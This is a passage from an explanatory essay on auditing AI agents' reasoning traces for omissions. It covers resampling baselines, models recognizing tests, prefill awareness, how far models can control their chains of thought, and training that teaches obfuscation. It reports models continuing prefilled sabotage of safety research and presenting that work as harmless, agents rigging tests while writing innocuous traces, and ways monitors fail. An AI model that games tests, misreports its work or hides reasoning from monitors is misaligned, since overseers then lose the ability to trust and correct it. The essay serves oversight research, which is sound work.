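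The terms investigators use reflect the same uncertainty. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* called the problem "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's September assessment called it "biased reasoning", and AISI used "motivated reasoning" in October. "Biased" describes the direction of the errors, while "motivated" also gives a reason for them, and there is better evidence for the direction than for the reason. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

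An operator can respond to a gap without resolving that disagreement. If the release agent never mentions users, the operator can have a person check each release for harm to them. But claiming that the agent is hiding the danger requires evidence that it mentions users more often when doing so would have no consequences, and that a change in wording or relevance doesn't explain the difference.

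## When the model expects to be resampled

To show that the release agent mentions users more often when a mention has no consequences, an evaluator has to compare resampled traces. This comparison relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent writes freely when a mention has no consequences, which could be false if it has learned to leave users out everywhere. The second is that the agent writes the same things in a replay as it does at work, which could be false if it can tell when someone is checking.

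### Every sample comes from the same policy

A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next token after any text. The release agent has no memory of its other runs, so it can't coordinate its 200 traces. But if its policy gives almost no probability to a sentence about users after a certain prompt, that probability is equally low in every run, and the traces can consistently leave users out without coordination. Resampling can reveal an omission that varies by chance, because the subject will eventually come up in one of the traces. If the policy never raises the subject, more traces only give a more precise estimate of how rarely it appears.

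The method then depends entirely on its baseline. The evaluator wants to know the gap between the true baseline rate b and the agent's rate p, but can only measure the gap between a comparison rate b꜀ and p:

b꜀ − p = (b − p) − (b − b꜀)

The last term is the error in the baseline, and more sampling doesn't reduce it. Suppose an unhindered agent would mention users 30 percent of the time, the release agent never does, and a comparison model that has learned mostly the same habits does so 2 percent of the time. With 10,000 traces from each model, the evaluator would measure a gap of 2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, when the true gap is 30 points.

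Evaluators are more likely to notice a shared omission if they use several baselines. They could compare the agent with an earlier checkpoint and with models from two other developers, then investigate further if any of these mentions users much more often than the agent does. This costs more and produces more false alarms, since one of those models may write about users for reasons that don't apply to the agent. Developers would also have to keep old checkpoints and give outside evaluators access to them.

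### Telling a replay from ordinary use

Suppose the agent recognizes a share s of replays as artificial. If it mentions users at rate pᵣ in those replays and at rate pₒ in the others, the evaluator will observe:

replay rate = s × pᵣ + (1 − s) × pₒ

The evaluator wants to know pₒ, assuming that unrecognized replays resemble ordinary use. Recognition can raise or lower the observed rate. An agent that thinks it is in a safety test may write about users because it expects a test to require caution, while one that thinks the whole company is simulated may ignore them because it believes there are no users to harm.

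Recognition especially weakens the best test for strategic suppression, which is to change the stated audience. In the earlier example, the evaluator told the agent that no human would review the release, and expected it to mention users in 20 percent of traces if the omission was strategic and 5 percent if it was innocent. Suppose a strategic agent believes this statement in only a quarter of runs, and mentions users in 20 percent of those runs and 1 percent of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 1 = 5.75 percent, almost the same as the innocent agent's. A large increase in mentions would still suggest a strategic omission, but the lack of one would no longer count against it.

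### Text the model did not write

Replays often contain text that an evaluator has edited or taken from another model. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to notice such text "prefill awareness". Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on where they placed the text, but 95 percent of inserted reasoning under the most effective prompting. Warning models that someone might have inserted text also raised detection, but made them disown more of their own text.

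Models rarely point out that a reply has been replaced unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which they had sometimes replaced one of the assistant's replies. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original replies from replacements with an AUC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. So if a trace doesn't mention tampering, an evaluator still can't conclude that the model accepted the edited transcript as its own.

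A model can disown text without recognizing who wrote it. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of transcripts in which the assistant had seriously misbehaved in earlier turns, but the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this way by itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own text. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding transcripts they showed it, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

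Evaluators can easily remove stray tags. Differences in style are harder to remove, and getting a model to accept a decision it would not have made is harder still. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to measure separately how often a model detects inserted text and how often it returns to its usual behavior.

A model may also react to unfamiliar text in ways it doesn't report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token:

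H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in models with about 70 billion. When models explicitly reported that someone had prefilled their answer, they relied on a different internal mechanism. Asking a model whether it wrote a passage therefore doesn't fully measure how it responds to that passage.

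This complicates using earlier checkpoints as a baseline. Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The version trained only to predict text showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text. A difference appeared after the next stage and later widened. If an evaluator replays the release agent's transcript on an earlier checkpoint, the transcript is off-policy for that checkpoint, and the two versions may also react differently to off-policy text. Starting both versions from the original prompt is safer.

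In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described tests that depend on inserted text. Another model wrote the beginning of an attempt to sabotage research, AISI cut the attempt off at various points, and the model under test took over. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four sabotaged research without inserted text of this kind.

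A low rate could mean that a model recognized the sabotage as wrong, or that it noticed the earlier steps weren't its own. AISI considers these tests less direct evidence than tests without a prepared beginning, but notes that one model could inherit another's unfinished work when researchers use several models. All four models could also reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

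The tests also found omissions in what models presented to users. When the earlier reasoning discussed sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often. The omissions were visible in the reasoning traces, even though all the models could recognize the tests when asked.

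### Recognizing a simulation or a test

In the 100 simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and every other model in less than 10 percent. AISI left Astra out of its main replays because it recognized the simulation too often. That leaves about 33 of Astra's 300 runs without such a statement. An evaluator could analyze only those runs, but they may come from the most convincing scenarios, or Astra may have suspected the same thing without writing it down.

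Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish the belief that a setting is simulated from the belief that it is an alignment test. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more readily than real ones, whereas one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave better than usual. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

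The second belief is central to the disagreement about newer Claude models, which attacked much less often than Mythos 5. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the exercises. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45 percent of the time. The newer Claude models recognized possible alignment tests much more often, both in their reasoning and when asked. The lower attack rates that Kumari reports from Anthropic's own replays can't settle the disagreement, because better behavior and better recognition of tests would both lower the rate.

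Recognition also weakens the bounds that evaluators calculate from a count of zero. The bound of about 1 percent on Opus 5.5's attack rate, for example, depends on all 300 runs resembling ordinary use. If the model had recognized 60 percent of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 120 would provide much evidence about ordinary use, and the bound would be about 2.5 percent. If it had recognized every run, there would be no useful bound.

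AISI recommends treating misbehavior as important evidence even when a model says its setting is simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use. That seems right, since Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. If recognizing a test tends to make the release agent more thorough, an omission that persists in tests is probably at least as common in real use.

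More realistic replays solve part of the problem. In earlier tests of Claude models, AISI improved the software environment until the models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run in it from real deployment data. But when asked, the models could still recognize the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. An evaluator could avoid this by replaying the release agent's actual decisions instead of inventing a scenario with an obvious danger. But few real releases will contain a serious danger to users, so the evaluator would need many of them and permission to use the company's data.

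Evidence from activations can help show whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then wrote about being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement over them. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test merely made the model more mindful of its ethical principles, and found no sign of intent to deceive.

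Running the same experiment on the newer Claude models could help resolve the disagreement about them, but it requires access to a model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack. It would also need a control, because suppressing suspicion might make a model less cautious in general. Researchers could suppress unrelated features by a similar amount and check whether misbehavior rises just as much.

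### How far models can control their traces

Recognizing a test would matter less if models couldn't change what they write in their reasoning. In early 2026, it seemed that they mostly couldn't. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of traces. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

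*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, by Yueh-Han Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, gives more detail on the same experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its final output. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised control over their reasoning by up to 4 percentage points. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and one OLMo-3 model lost more than 90 percent of its control during reinforcement learning.

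GPT-6 Astra has weakened this reassurance. OpenAI found that Astra can control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its traces. Monitors that see only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though, according to Forkast. Within a week of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

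An overall control score may also hide the ability most relevant to omissions. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared 12 models on two tasks that required leaving something out of the reasoning and six that required adding or restyling text. Models that did well on one omission task tended to do well on the other (ρ = 0.74), and scores on the other six tasks also tended to rise together. But the average correlation between the two groups of tasks was −0.29. Models that were better at leaving things out often had lower monitorability, while those better at adding or restyling text more often had higher monitorability. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the omission scores separately.

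With only 12 models and two omission tasks, this pattern is suggestive at best. Leaving out a word is also different from leaving out a consideration, because a model can avoid the word and still express the consideration in other words. And a model that can omit something when told to won't necessarily do so without an instruction.

### Training that penalizes visible intent

Training can lead a model to omit things from its reasoning that it couldn't omit on request. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of OpenAI's experiment with a coding agent that rigged its tests. The researchers told the agent not to change the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests.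 They could therefore identify cheating without relying on the reasoning trace.

When an agent was trained in the ordinary way, a monitor that read only its trace eventually caught nearly all of its cheating. The researchers then trained another agent, lowering its reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. Early in training, this agent solved more problems than the first and did not cheat more. Later it began to cheat while writing traces that seemed harmless.

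Resampling the penalized agent would have produced more traces that looked harmless. The researchers could see that something was missing because they had an unpenalized agent for comparison and a separate record of each agent's actions. The experiment doesn't show that the penalized agent aimed to deceive the monitor. Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns a higher reward, which here was cheating without writing about it.

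Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on traces, even if the resulting model is slightly weaker or more expensive to run. They call this drawback a "monitorability tax". Following the recommendation also means developers can't train the traces to be suitable for users, but OpenAI suggests showing users a summary written by a separate model. Evaluators would still need the original traces.

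It may also be difficult to keep all pressure off the trace. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find flaws in training tasks, then fixed them. They worried that fixing only those flaws might gradually favor cheating the monitor couldn't find, though they saw no evidence of this. Later work found that traces can become less informative even without any penalty on them. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that rewarding only success on the task sharply reduced monitors' accuracy in two mathematical settings. Adding pressure from a monitor made the problem worse in both settings and in a third, programming.

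According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that supervising only a model's final output can also make its reasoning less revealing, and that this effect generalizes to other tasks. So even if the developer never penalized the contents of a model's reasoning, an evaluator can't assume that a trace is complete.

### When the task needs the reasoning

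A more optimistic argument is that models can't leave out reasoning they need to finish a task. Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer afterward from reasoning that performs a computation the model couldn't do without writing it out. They tested this on Google's Gemini models with two kinds of planted hint. A simple hint states the answer. A complex hint requires a calculation, for example that the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C.

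Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. All of them sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, which made hinted answers 3 to 38 percentage points more common than without a hint. For complex hints, the largest such increase was 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation. In a related finding, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues reported that models had less control over their reasoning when they needed it to answer correctly.

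Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot measured this need by comparing how well each model could decode a hint with and without reasoning:

need for reasoning = accuracy with a trace − accuracy when answering immediately

Most of the models needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. As models improve, they may be able to do more tasks without writing out their steps. Models often wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30 percent. This is reassuring about current models, but Dhoot warns that training against monitors could end their habit of writing out steps they don't need.

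The argument also covers only the considerations that a task requires. The release agent might have to write several pages to work out whether 40 software components are compatible, but it can do that and approve the release without thinking about users. Making the task harder would produce more reasoning about components, but the lack of any mention of users would be no more informative.

The operator could instead change the task so that it requires the missing consideration. For example, before approving a release, the agent might have to calculate from the company's records how many customers would lose data if the update failed. If it can't do this without written steps, those steps will appear in the trace. But the operator has to know in advance that harm to customers matters. And because the new requirement prompts the agent to consider that harm, the trace would show how well the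 agent reasons about it, but not whether the agent would have thought of it unprompted.
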